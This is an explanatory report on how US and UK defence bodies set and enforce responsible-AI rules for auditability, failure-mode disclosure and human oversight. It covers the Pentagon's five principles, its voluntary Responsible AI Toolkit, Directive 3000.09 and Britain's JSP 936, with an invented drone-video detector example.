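# Responsible AI rules in defence procurement: are auditability and human oversight enforced?

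## What defence organisations mean by responsible AI, and what enforcing it would take

Defence organisations use the term "responsible AI" for their rules on developing, buying and using artificial intelligence lawfully and safely. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020. It was the first military to do so, according to *Responsible AI*, a web page of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). Britain, NATO and Japan have since published their own rules.

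These documents ask for much the same things. Auditability means that someone outside the team can reconstruct from records how people built and tested a system, and how they used it in a given decision. Failure-mode disclosure means that the supplier or developer states in writing the conditions in which a system gives wrong results. Human oversight means that people can understand, correct and stop a system, from its design to its retirement. Approving single outputs, such as a proposed target, is only part of human oversight.

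In defence, these demands address two dangers. The first is an opaque kill chain, in which nobody can establish afterwards what the software contributed to a strike. The kill chain is the armed forces' term for the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. The second danger is a fragile dependency, which is reliance on a supplier, model or service that the military cannot replace quickly and whose loss or change would disable a military function.

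The rules have to cover many uses of AI. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, put the number of AI uses reported across the Pentagon at 378 as of February 2026. The examples in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, include automatic target recognition and software agents.

### The five principles of 2020

The Defense Innovation Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon on technology, spent 15 months on the principles and consulted AI specialists, officials and the public. The Pentagon adopted them in February 2020 for combat and non-combat uses alike. As the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* sets them out, they come to this:

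- Responsible: staff exercise appropriate judgement and care, and stay answerable for how they develop, deploy and use AI.
- Equitable: the Pentagon takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- Traceable: relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology and its development, with "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources and design procedures and documentation".
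- Reliable: each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and testing covers its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for its whole life.
- Governable: a system can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can disengage or switch off one that misbehaves.

Auditability rests on the traceable principle. Traceability is the Pentagon's term for keeping the records and methods that make an audit possible, but the wording does not establish a right to audit. The "relevant personnel" who must understand the system need not include anyone outside the programme. Human oversight draws on the responsible principle, which keeps a person answerable, and the governable principle, which calls for an off switch. No principle is specifically about failure-mode disclosure. It can be derived from the reliable principle, since nobody can define a system's proper uses without knowing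 where it fails, but none of the principles explicitly requires suppliers to document those failures.

The board's 2019 draft was stricter in one respect. As reported by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2019), it said human beings would remain responsible for the "outcomes" of AI systems as well as for their development, deployment and use. The adopted text omits outcomes. This is a loss for targeting, because an officer can accept responsibility for using a system and still dispute responsibility for the results.

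None of the five principles specifies an inspector, a duty of the supplier or a penalty. CDAO's page nonetheless states that the Pentagon does not develop or deploy AI unless it accords with them. But EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that GAO asked ten Pentagon components about one AI system each in mid-2025, and that in four cases the respondents knew of no requirement that matched the six tenets through which the Pentagon applies its principles. GAO cautioned that the ten cases cannot be generalised to the whole department, but they do show that adopting a principle does not automatically create a requirement.

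The meaning of the term has also changed. In January 2026 the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, issued a strategy under which, according to GAO's summary, responsible AI involves using models free from usage restrictions that might limit lawful military applications.

### Principle, toolkit, directive, statute, clause

The same sentence about keeping records could stand in any of five kinds of document. Its force would differ each time.

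| Instrument | Whom it binds | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | Pentagon staff, in terms so general that a breach is hard to show | Criticism, perhaps a new policy |
| Toolkit or guidebook | Teams that choose to use it, or whose superiors order them to | Usually nothing |
| Directive or instruction | Organisations and staff inside the Pentagon | Superiors can halt the programme or discipline staff; the leadership can also change the rule |
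| Statute | The Pentagon, including its Secretary, and others whom the text names | Congress can investigate or withhold money; courts can act if someone has the right to sue |
| Contract clause | The parties that signed | The buyer can reject the product, withhold payment or terminate, as far as the contract allows |

Guidebooks, unlike instructions, do not bind programme offices. The Air Force has an AI buying guide, written with MIT, that takes a programme manager from defining the problem to specifying what the supplier must deliver. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a study by a US Navy engineering officer, rates it the most structured process available in any of the services. Yet programme offices adopt it inconsistently because it is informal and optional. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit, which helps project teams find and reduce risks at each stage of development,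 is also an informal, optional guide.

A Department of Defense directive binds only the department itself. *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), on autonomy in weapons, applies only to the Pentagon's own offices, military departments, commands and agencies. A software company has to meet the directive's terms only if a contract includes them.

Statutes bind the Pentagon's leadership too. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 orders the Pentagon to form a team that will set standards for the performance, testing, security and ethical use of AI models, and the Secretary cannot cancel that duty. Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum provides for a Barrier Removal Board that can waive a requirement for a programme in a given case, but Courtney notes that the board can waive only non-statutory requirements. Congress can still weaken the requirements it has set. Gledhill, in *How Acquisition Reform Could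 Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe*, objected to provisions in a 2025 defence bill that would roll back testing requirements and suppliers' disclosure of cost data.

Contract clauses bind the supplier directly, but they bind only the signatories. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) lists this among the main complaints against "regulation by contract". Remedies vary with the type of agreement. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for US government purchases, a company in dispute with the government must usually keep working and claim money later. Press reports suggest that the Pentagon's recent deals with AI developers are other transaction agreements, which lie outside most of the ordinary procurement rules. Under these agreements, the parties have only the dispute procedures they negotiated. When one company builds another's model into its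 own platform, the terms governing the model's use may be in a private agreement between the two companies.

Officials know how to turn a principle into a contract clause. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes three templates that John Tenaglia, the Pentagon's head of contracting policy, sent to its buying offices in October 2026. The office that needs the system uses one to select transparency requirements. Another supplies text for telling bidders which documents to hand over, and the last gives wording for the contract. The templates cover President Trump's principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" for language models, which are unrelated to the five principles of 2020, but the method would work equally well for audit logs or failure reports. It would also meet the same obstacle, which is that contractors further from a model's original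 developer will generally have less information to give, according to an attachment to Tenaglia's memorandum.

### Where a purchase could meet a check

A defence purchase begins when the office that needs a system writes the requirements it must meet. "The system must be auditable" is too vague to test, but a tester can check a requirement that the system store the input data, the model version and the operator's response for every recommendation. Timing also matters, because engineers settle the software architecture, training data and mechanisms for human oversight early, and later changes are difficult and costly, as Anke Allenhöfer, a lawyer at a defence technology company, points out in the Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026).

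The solicitation, or invitation to bid, turns the requirement into criteria for choosing a supplier. Allenhöfer would exclude any product that fails verifiable tests of compliance with the law of war, and would award extra marks for explainability, traceability, robustness and auditability. The extra marks give companies a reason to invest in those qualities, but a system that keeps poor records could still win on price or speed. A buyer who considers it essential to be able to reconstruct a strike would therefore have to make auditability mandatory.

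Once the contract is signed, any access the buyer failed to secure may cost extra or be unavailable. According to Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026), the federal government most commonly buys AI as ordinary commercial software, on commercial terms. If those terms give the Pentagon no right to logs or test results, an auditor may later have no records to examine. If they give it no practical way to move its data to a rival product, the Pentagon begins a fragile dependence on the supplier. Buyers could learn from one another's contracts, but officials at the Pentagon and three other agencies told GAO, in a separate review of AI purchases, that their policies did not require them to collect such lessons.

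The next step is TEVV (testing, evaluation, verification and validation), which is meant to show that a system does what is required in the conditions of use. A 2024 Pentagon manual requires the government's test data to be independent of the contractor's training data, so that a system cannot pass because it has already seen the answers. Testers may assemble their results into an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is trustworthy enough for a specific range of conditions. A supplier's disclosure of failure modes would be most useful at this stage, because testers could use it to decide which weaknesses to probe. There is no settled standard for how much evidence is enough. Courtney found that each service sets its own thresholds and that approval by one creates no presumption of approval by another.

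Before software is fielded, it needs an authorisation to operate, which is a security official's formal permission to run it on a government network. This is a gate in the strict sense, because the programme cannot go on until a named official approves it. Courtney says getting one routinely takes three to six months or longer. The authorisation covers the security of the network, so a targeting model can hold a valid one and still mistake a bus for a missile launcher. Weapons also undergo a legal review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges states to check new weapons, means and methods of warfare against international law. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

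AI systems need more checking after initial testing than a rifle or a truck does, because they keep changing through retraining, software updates and new data. A test result applies only to the version tested. In an article for the Lieber Institute, Allenhöfer therefore calls for a new weapons review whenever a system changes beyond a certain threshold, and for contracts that require the manufacturer to accept the review and make any resulting changes. These reviews would have to be quick, because Hegseth asks in his memorandum for the newest models to be in use within 30 days of their public release. Someone must also monitor the system in use. EconoTimes reported that in GAO's survey of ten systems, seven respondents expected continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment and three did not know.

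When a model is retired, somebody has to decide whether a replacement is ready and whether to keep the old model and its logs. Nobody can re-examine a past strike without them.

### The kill chain and the two kinds of targeting system

US forces commonly divide the kill chain into six steps: find, fix (establish the exact location), track, target (choose a weapon and obtain approval), engage and assess. Software can contribute to any of them. The rules that apply depend largely on whether the software advises a person or controls a weapon.

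A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends targets or actions for a person to decide on. Militaries have used such systems since the 1970s (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026, *Stop Saying "AI"*). Early ones relied on intricate, handwritten decision trees. Newer ones learn patterns from data and can pick out tanks or soldiers in live sensor feeds, or search telephone calls and social media posts for intelligence. The Pentagon's Maven, dating from 2017, detects and identifies objects in imagery and video and directs analysts to unusual activity.

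An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Directive 3000.09 applies to such weapons and to semi-autonomous ones, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. Breaking Defense reported that the directive's 2023 revision added ethical principles that new weapons programmes must follow and a full-page flowchart of go/no-go decisions. If software identifies a building as a possible target, an officer approves it and a pilot drops an ordinary bomb, the software does not normally go through the directive's review because it is not itself a weapon system. The law of war still applies to the strike, and the five principles, the testing rules and the contract apply to the software.

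US policy does not require a "human in the loop" for autonomous weapons, as Horowitz (2025) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, although many people believe it does. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, writes that the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons has exposed a lack of agreement on what the term "autonomous weapons" means.

The lighter treatment of decision-support systems makes sense if the person who decides is a real check. Wood and colleagues note that a common objection to this assumption is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. Even if a human approves every strike, the kill chain is still opaque when an officer approves a target within seconds and nobody stores what the screen showed.

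### Five questions for judging enforcement

Civil aviation is an example of enforcement that mostly works. In the United States, an airliner may not fly without an airworthiness certificate, which the Federal Aviation Administration issues, not the airline. Mechanics must log their repairs. After a serious fault, the agency can ground every aircraft of a type, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after two crashes. Operators must apply in writing for exemptions, and the agency publishes its decisions. But the agency had delegated much of the MAX's certification work to Boeing's own employees, a weakness that the case exposed.

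The same questions apply to any rule on military AI: whether it is binding, who checks compliance and whether they are independent of the programme, what record must exist, what happens after a failure, and who can grant a waiver.

Whether a rule is binding depends on the type of document and its verbs; "should consider" in a directive is little more binding than a principle. It is less clear who checks compliance, at least in the Pentagon. CDAO writes the guidance, while the services and agencies carry it out with their own people and money. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that CDAO's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. CDAO has since become the Super Intelligence Office, and its public website lists only two officials, according to *Questions about DOD's frontier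 AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026). GAO is independent of the programmes, but it examines samples after the event and can only make recommendations.

A useful record links each output to a specific version of the model and a specific person's decision, and it has to exist before anything goes wrong. An investigator can't reconstruct a particular strike from a general description of how the system works. The consequences of a failure also have to reach someone with the power to change the system. A programme manager whose superiors judge them by delivery dates has little reason to stop because of a critical paragraph in an audit.

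Waivers matter as much as the rules, because a requirement that officials routinely waive is not enforced in practice. Enforcement therefore depends partly on whether the official who grants a waiver is also responsible for speed, and whether anyone outside the programme sees the reasons. The Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements and is also charged with clearing delays. *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a commentary on the January 2026 strategy, warns of a widening gap between that waiver authority and the capacity to oversee it, as retirements, buyouts and job cuts shrink the acquisition workforce that would have to judge each case.

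## The Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit

The Responsible AI Toolkit is a website where Pentagon project teams can work through a long series of questions about an AI system, from the first idea to retirement, and find software that helps them answer. CDAO released it in November 2023 to turn the five principles of 2020 into practical steps. The questions cover records, failures and human control in far more detail than the principles do, but the site's introduction, CDAO's *Responsible AI Toolkit*, describes the process as voluntary and says it "does not, in itself, possess any legal or policy authority".

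### From worksheets to a toolkit

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology for the armed forces, made an early attempt to put the principles into practice. In 2021 it published guidelines for its own AI projects with companies, along with worksheets for planning, development and deployment. Teams used the planning worksheets to establish who owned the data, who was responsible for the mission and how to go back to the old system if the new one failed.

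Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, set six priorities in May 2021 and signed a department-wide plan, the *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway*, in June 2022. Brooks's *The DoD's Approach to Responsible AI & The Responsible AI Toolkit* lists the priorities as governance, the trust of the troops who use AI, the product and acquisition life cycle, the validation of requirements, cooperation at home and abroad, and the workforce. The Pathway divided them into 64 tasks, or "lines of effort", and assigned each to an office or component. CDAO officials told GAO that one of the first tasks the components completed was to designate or hire people to lead the rest.

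CDAO's *RAI Toolkit Executive Summary* calls the toolkit the cornerstone of the Pathway. Its designers drew on DIU's worksheets, the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and IEEE 7000, an engineering standard for handling ethical concerns during design. They released it as a "minimum viable product", a first working version to improve later. They promised several additions, including "an acquisition toolkit with standardized contract language", which would have let buyers bind suppliers directly. Brooks still listed an acquisition version as future work in 2024, and no finished one appears to be public. In December 2024, CDAO added a version for generative AI, which produces text, images or code.

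### The six steps of SHIELD

The questions make up the SHIELD assessment, named after the initials of its six steps. For each question, CDAO distinguishes between the person who does the work, the person who is accountable and gives final approval, and those who support, advise or only need to know. In a typical programme, the work is divided roughly as follows.

| Step | Who mainly does it | What it leaves on file |
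|---|---|---|
| Set foundations | The unit that needs the system, the official who writes the requirements, legal and ethics advisers | A description of the intended use; the laws and policies that apply, with reasons |
| Hone operationalizations | The requirements official, risk and data specialists, developers | Statements of concern, a risk assessment, measures and thresholds, a data card |
| Improve and innovate | Developers, in government or at the supplier | Statements of concern, updated with the fixes |
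| Evaluate status | Test specialists and trial users | Test results, new risk scores, an updated model card |
| Log for traceability | The programme manager, with senior leaders reviewing | Incident log, audit procedures, lessons learned |
| Detect via continuous monitoring | The unit using the system, with developers and testers | Monitoring results, revised assessments, a retirement plan |

A data card describes where a model's data came from and what flaws they have. A model card describes the model's performance and limits.

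CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* describes how a team sets foundations before anyone builds or buys a system. The team first looks up similar projects and past incidents. It then identifies the "senior responsible owner(s)" who will hold the ethical, legal and safety risks, and sets the limits of proper use. The team also decides how much direct human control the system needs and whether any of its automated decisions will require a person's approval.

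The team hones the operationalizations by turning those intentions into measurable criteria. CDAO asks how the team will measure error rates and failure modes, including in rare situations, and how it plans to oversee the vendor. Each requirement and concern then needs a benchmark for success and failure. CDAO also asks for a list of anticipated failures, a way to detect them, and a process for stopping the system or going back to an earlier version. Other questions concern stale or unrepresentative data, automation bias among users, and whether AI suits the task at all, which could end the project if it does not.

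This step comes closest to failure-mode disclosure. But the buyer's team can answer the questions well only if the supplier shares its test results, and a voluntary assessment does not give the team a right to see them.

Improving and innovating means reducing the problems on the list. The site offers a database of more than 70 tools, most of them open-source products that CDAO does not endorse. For the governable principle, a developer might choose a tool that estimates the uncertainty in a model's answer, or one that flags images unlike any in the training data.

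In the evaluation step, testers examine the sensors, the data and the model separately and then together. CDAO asks whether they have tested for natural disturbances, hostile attacks, data poisoning and human error, and whether users understand the outputs. Operational tests follow on the hardware the unit will use. CDAO also asks the team to train users in the system's limitations and to check whether the training worked.

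Logging for traceability includes a channel for raising concerns, protection for whistleblowers, analysis of the root causes of failures, and procedures for auditing the system, its components and its users. The incident questions cover whether the team properly logs "system failures". In a kill chain, this could miss a strike on the wrong vehicle, which may not look like a software failure at the time. If the system keeps detailed records only when somebody reports a fault, an investigator will have little evidence for reconstructing that strike.

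The last step, detection, continues for as long as the system is in use. The team watches for drift (a gradual mismatch between the model and the world), loss of skill among users, misuse and unplanned uses. CDAO asks for a plan to update the assessment when the system gains new functions, when it is trained on new kinds of data or when conditions change. It also asks for a retirement plan that covers the software and data.

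### Statements of concern and the risk guide

A statement of concern is a note of one or two sentences on a risk, or sometimes an opportunity, that the team tracks throughout the system's life. The team records its likely impact and probability, gives it a priority and proposes ways to deal with it. CDAO's *Appendix 4. Statements of Concern Worksheet* calls these notes "the thread that runs through each stage". They could help an auditor see when a team first knew of a weakness and what it did next.

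Teams can score the risks using a companion document, CDAO's *Defense AI Guide on Risk* (DAGR), which groups risks into six categories: social, technological, operational, political, economic and sustainability. For instance, a supplier's poor performance is an economic risk, and a cyber weakness in its software is a technological risk. CDAO recommends addressing problems in the data first, then those in infrastructure, security, accountability, resources and the running of the model, because mistakes in the data undermine everything built on it.

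The team rates each risk twice, before and after taking steps to reduce it. It rates the likelihood as very unlikely (up to about 20%), unlikely (21–50%), likely (51–80%) or very likely (81–100%), and the consequence as minor, modest, major or extreme, terms the team defines itself. CDAO gives a score of 12 to a likely event with an extreme consequence, and 4 if the event becomes very unlikely. Those scores are consistent with multiplying two four-point scales (3 × 4 and 1 × 4). The team then adds up the scores under each heading.

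Decision-makers choose the acceptable limits. CDAO offers an example in which every risk scores below 6, no heading totals 30 or more, and there is zero risk of human or environmental harm. No targeting system could meet the last condition. Without it, the limits are loose. An event with extreme consequences and a one-in-five chance of happening would score 4 and pass. Thorough teams are also more likely to exceed the limit on totals, because each risk they list adds to the sum.

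When one system depends on another, a team using DAGR estimates the strength of the dependence as a percentage and passes on that share of the risk. In CDAO's example, a system with a social-risk total of 7 and a 30% influence on a second system adds 2.1 to the second system's total. This may be reasonable for errors that spread from one model to another, but it is a poor measure of a fragile dependency, because the second system may stop working altogether if a supplier withdraws the first.

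### An invented example: a vehicle detector for drone video

Suppose an army unit wants software to find missile launchers in drone video. The software draws a box around each vehicle and labels it as a launcher, another military vehicle or a civilian vehicle. An analyst checks every launcher label before sending it to the officers who choose targets, so the software is a decision-support system. When setting foundations, the team limits the software's use to daylight and desert terrain and names a colonel as the senior responsible owner.

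The team writes this statement of concern: "In dust or low sun, the detector may label civilian buses and lorries as missile launchers. An analyst who trusts the label may pass a civilian vehicle on as a target." The team judges the event likely over a year of use and its consequence extreme, which gives a score of 12.

The metric is the share of civilian vehicles in dusty or low-sun video that the detector labels as launchers. The team sets the threshold at 0.5%. To reduce the risk of a detector passing by chance, it requires the upper 95% confidence limit, roughly the highest error rate consistent with the result, to be below that threshold. The detector must also find at least 90% of real launchers, because otherwise one that never reported a launcher would pass.

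The first version mislabels 31 of 2,000 civilian vehicles, or 1.55%, and fails. The developers add dusty footage to the training data, along with a tool that replaces the label with "unidentified" when an image looks unfamiliar. On 2,000 new vehicles the detector makes four errors. The programme manager files this entry:

| Field | Log entry |
|---|---|
| Concern | No. 7: civilian vehicles labelled as launchers in dust or low sun |
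| Version and data | Model 2.3; 2,000 civilian vehicles from video not used in training |
| Result | 4 errors (0.2%); upper 95% limit 0.46%; threshold 0.5%; pass |
| Launchers found | 91%; threshold 90%; pass |
| Risk score | 12 before the fixes, 4 after |
| Limits on use | Daylight and desert only; an analyst checks every launcher label |
| Accountable | The colonel, as senior responsible owner |
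| Reassess if | The model, terrain or type of target changes, or errors in a monthly sample exceed 0.5% |

In January the unit moves to a snow-covered plain. The change of terrain triggers a new assessment, and in the first sample the detector mislabels nine of 1,000 civilian vehicles, or 0.9%. The colonel has the launcher label switched off, and the team goes back to the second step to collect winter footage.

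The example also shows how much the choice of threshold matters. If the drones filmed 10,000 civilian vehicles and ten launchers in dusty conditions during a day in the desert, the detector would produce about 20 false launcher labels and nine correct ones at the tested error rates. About two-thirds of its launcher labels would be wrong, even though the system had passed. Whether 0.5% is good enough therefore depends on how many civilian vehicles are in the area and how carefully the analyst checks. Under the toolkit, the project team makes that judgement itself.

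### What is compulsory

The toolkit would not have forced this team to write the statement, set the threshold or stop in January. CDAO labels the most important questions "[GATE]" and says they "should all be addressed prior to continuing to the next stage". *DAGR, SHIELD, and the DoD Responsible AI Toolkit* (Johnson and Hanna, 2024), a presentation by the Pentagon's acting chief of responsible AI and a naval intelligence officer, describes the gates as "recommended considerations". That makes them weaker than a true gate such as the authorisation to operate. Each project may also set its own measures and thresholds.

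The word "must" also appears, but in optional documents. DAGR says stakeholders "must determine acceptable risk thresholds". It is voluntary, and CDAO does not intend its questions as go/no-go criteria. The *AI Cybersecurity RM Tailoring Guide*, from the Pentagon's chief information officer, says users "should" read it together with the toolkit.

The toolkit's clearest link to a binding rule is Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons. CDAO explains that the directive "now requires projects to demonstrate that they have plans in place" for consistency with the five principles and the Pathway. Projects can demonstrate this with a SHIELD assessment or in another way. Under the directive, an autonomous weapon also "will require a new senior review" if its algorithms, operating environment or targets change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. The invented detector only advises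 an analyst, so its move from desert to snow would not trigger that review.

No published regulation or standard contract clause appears to make a SHIELD assessment a condition of winning a contract or fielding a system. An individual buying office could require one in a contract, but for years such offices had little central direction on buying AI. GAO found that the Pentagon had issued no department-wide guidance on how its components should acquire AI, according to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*. Later, around the start of 2025, the Pentagon's inspector general, DoD OIG, found that CDAO was overdue in producing an AI policy and a plan for carrying out the Pentagon's AI adoption strategy. The delay left the rest of the department unclear about CDAO's responsibilities and caused confusion between CDAO and the chief information officer.

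### Evidence of use

The closest the toolkit has come to a public trial was a demonstration for industry on 30 November 2023, the month of its release. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University prepared it for CDAO. Participants imagined they were bidding to build one of four systems: a screening tool for job candidates, a system to recognise hostile forces in war zones, a tool for setting health insurance rates, or a program to answer questions about veterans' benefits. They discussed possible harms for 15 minutes, then looked through the toolkit's section on development and acquisition to check that their plans and budgets allowed for responsible AI. The organisers asked what would keep companies from using such a site, but the answers are not public.

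In February 2024 Johnson and Hanna described pilots across the department and "mock reviews" as future work. The tools for evaluating a project's progress and a dashboard for senior leaders were still in development. Brooks also listed pilots and practice reviews as plans. Both presentations mention a version for NATO, which shows that allies were interested but not that anyone had assessed a system with it.

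No completed SHIELD assessment is public. There is also no public count of the programmes that have used the toolkit, no published pilot result, and no outside evaluation of whether teams that use it field safer systems. Many assessments of military systems would be sensitive, but the Pentagon could publish the number completed without revealing much. It may not know that number, since a web version of the assessment, CDAO's *RAI Toolkit*, has teams export their answers as a PDF or data file but does not tell them to send the file to CDAO.

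GAO's survey of ten systems provides some outside evidence on the wider programme. Three years after Hicks signed the Pathway, four respondents knew of no matching requirement. This suggests that the Pathway had not reached everyone it was meant to guide, although their teams may still have opened the toolkit.

### The office behind the toolkit since 2025

CDAO's organisation chart from February 2025 still showed a Responsible AI unit (CDAO, 2025). Current and former officials told DefenseScoop that many senior leaders and technical staff then left CDAO while its future was uncertain. In August 2025 the Pentagon placed CDAO, whose head had reported directly to the Deputy Secretary, under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. This put responsible AI one level further from the department's top leadership. Oliverio reported that most of the Responsible AI Division's posts were empty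 by February 2026.

Coordination between the components also lapsed. The Responsible AI Working Council, the standing group where they share problems and methods, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), which summarises GAO's October 2026 review. CDAO officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. CDAO released that toolkit in December 2024, so preparing it can explain only the start of the gap. Officials from four components told GAO that they had problems during those months that the council could have helped with. The Air Force, for example, was building its own governance structure and had trouble learning what other components did.

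The council has met again since August 2025 but has no charter. GAO recommended that CDAO define the council's roles and how often it meets, and address the staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations.

The toolkit's risk guide was still online in January 2026, and CDAO still had a page linking to both versions of the toolkit in September. When CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office, its head, Cameron Stanley, said existing programmes would continue "uninterrupted", but Pentagon spokespeople gave Vincent no current information about the office's structure or leadership, so it is unclear who, if anyone, now maintains the toolkit. Its content may also change under a January 2026 order to align all the Pentagon's AI guidance with the new strategy.

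### Should the assessment be compulsory?

One argument for a voluntary tool is that military AI varies widely. A program that answers questions about benefits needs different tests from one that finds missile launchers, and the people who know each job are best placed to choose them. Johnson and Hanna add that existing assessments can overwhelm a small team and that research on responsible AI is still developing, so a fixed checklist would soon be out of date. A voluntary tool may also encourage candour, because a team that writes statements of concern for its own use has less reason to play down the risks than one whose funding depends on the answers. Teams also have some incentive to take part, because the paperwork can help them get through legal reviews and obtain an authorisation to operate.

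The argument against the toolkit is that the teams that most need the assessment may be the least likely to do it. A manager under pressure to deliver can skip it, choose easy questions or set a generous threshold without approval from anyone outside the project. Courtney found inconsistent adoption of the Air Force's optional buying guide, and there is little reason to expect the toolkit to be used more consistently. The records may also protect the team instead of exposing weak points. CDAO advertises that a project under scrutiny can quickly demonstrate its "due diligence", which gives the team a reason to write records that defend its decisions.

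The two sides conflict less than they seem to, because a rule can be compulsory without being rigid. The Pentagon could require every targeting system to have written concerns, measurable thresholds and a log, but let each project choose the figures. Someone outside the project would have to approve the thresholds and see the results. This would take time, make people somewhat less candid, and require more staff than the Responsible AI Division had in February 2026. CDAO's own specialists seem to have had something similar in mind. Johnson and Hanna described Directive 3000.09 as a "pathfinder" for requiring consistency with the principles in other policies, so they did not expect the requirement to apply only to weapons.

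## The UK's directive on dependable AI

The UK requires much of what the Pentagon's toolkit only recommends. Its main rulebook for military AI is Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, a policy document that covers the whole Ministry of Defence and the armed forces. The ministry had issued it internally by May 2024 and published Part 1 that November as *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). Part 1 contains the binding directions and Part 2 the guidance.

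The directive applies from the first idea for a system to its disposal. It covers software that recognises objects in surveillance imagery, tools that help commanders choose a course of action, and language models used in personnel work. It excludes public search engines, predictive text and low-risk uses of office software. The directive is therefore wider than the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which is limited to weapons, and applies even to a program that only suggests targets to an analyst.

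JSP 936 implements five ethical principles the ministry adopted in 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The responsibility principle requires accountability for the "outcomes" of AI systems. The Pentagon left that word out of its own principles in 2020.

### "Must", "should" and exceptions

In the directive, "must" marks a compulsory requirement and "should" marks good practice that staff apply as far as they can. Many of the provisions that matter most for auditability and supplier dependence use "should".

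The ministry also softened the compulsory part. Its cover note describes the document as "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. Teams that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how they will comply. For systems already in service, compliance is only recommended ("should").

A team that cannot meet a requirement may "tailor" it, which amounts to a waiver. The team must assess the added risk and manage it along with the project's other risks. A large departure could therefore raise the project's risk rating and send the project to a more senior approver. But Part 1 requires no separate approval for tailoring and no report of it outside the organisation. It also sets no penalty for breaking the rules.

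### Who approves a risky system

A project must have an ethical risk assessment at the start and again whenever a material change alters its risks. The assessors combine the likelihood of harm with its impact to reach one of five ratings, and the rating determines who must approve the project.

| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or ministers "by exception" |
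| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the committees that approve requirements and investments |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation running the project, which can delegate the decision |

Projects with higher risk ratings must pass this check whatever their price. A cheap project with a high ethical risk may have to go to a top committee that would not otherwise review it.

The weak point is the rating, because it measures residual risk, the risk that remains if the safeguards are "in place and working as intended". Suppose a British unit proposed the invented vehicle detector from the previous section. The team might consider the danger of striking a civilian bus severe, but lower the rating to moderate because it assumes the analyst will catch most false labels. The unit's own organisation could then approve the detector. If automation bias leads the analyst to accept false labels,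 the safeguard has failed and the decision was made at too low a level.

AI used "in kinetic effects", the ministry's term for applying physical force, merits "special attention", as do novel and contentious uses. Staff must refer such projects to the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, the ministry's AI policy team, "where the level of ethical risk warrants top-level departmental ownership". It is unclear whether that condition applies to every project or only to those outside the special categories. If it applies to every project, a team could avoid referring a weapons project by rating its ethical risk as moderate.

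Some duties continue after approval. When the invented detector moved from desert to snow, the American toolkit left it to the team to reassess the system and switch off the launcher label. Under JSP 936, the team would have had to check that the system was still within its approved operating conditions. If the system behaved outside acceptable bounds, the team would also have had to withdraw it until someone "at the appropriate level" had reviewed it. Part 1 does not specify who gives the order to stop.

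### What goes on file

The directive's requirements for records are much more specific than the five American principles.

| Stage | Compulsory | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | An analysis of hazards; a description of the operating conditions | Measurable performance requirements and a way to test each one |
| Data | A record of where the data came from; separate sets for training, testing and independent verification | Verification data collected separately from training data |
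| Model | Enough information for people to use the model with an understanding of its risks | A list of assumptions, dependencies, "known errors and weaknesses"; written reasons for design choices |
| Testing | Demonstrations at the limits of the intended conditions and beyond them; new tests after updates | Evidence that the tests covered enough |
| Use | Monitoring of performance and of the operating environment | A specialist's check on outputs that support risky decisions |

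The directive only partly requires disclosure of how a model can fail. Every model intended for real use must come with information about its risks, but this only "should" include known errors and weaknesses. Developers must also analyse how the system could fail and tell the person who owns the risk about any failure they cannot design out. Before anyone reuses or retrains a model, the risk owner must have enough information to understand the danger.

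These records would let an auditor reconstruct how a team built and tested a system, but would be less help in reconstructing a strike. Part 1 does not require a targeting tool to log each recommendation and the operator's response, although it cites other internal policies, without naming them, that may require this. The ministry accepts that explaining an individual output may be impossible and relies on testing to establish the overall level of risk.

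An audit of a strike also needs a record of its results. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026), an article for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, criticises the ministry for failing to record civilian harm.

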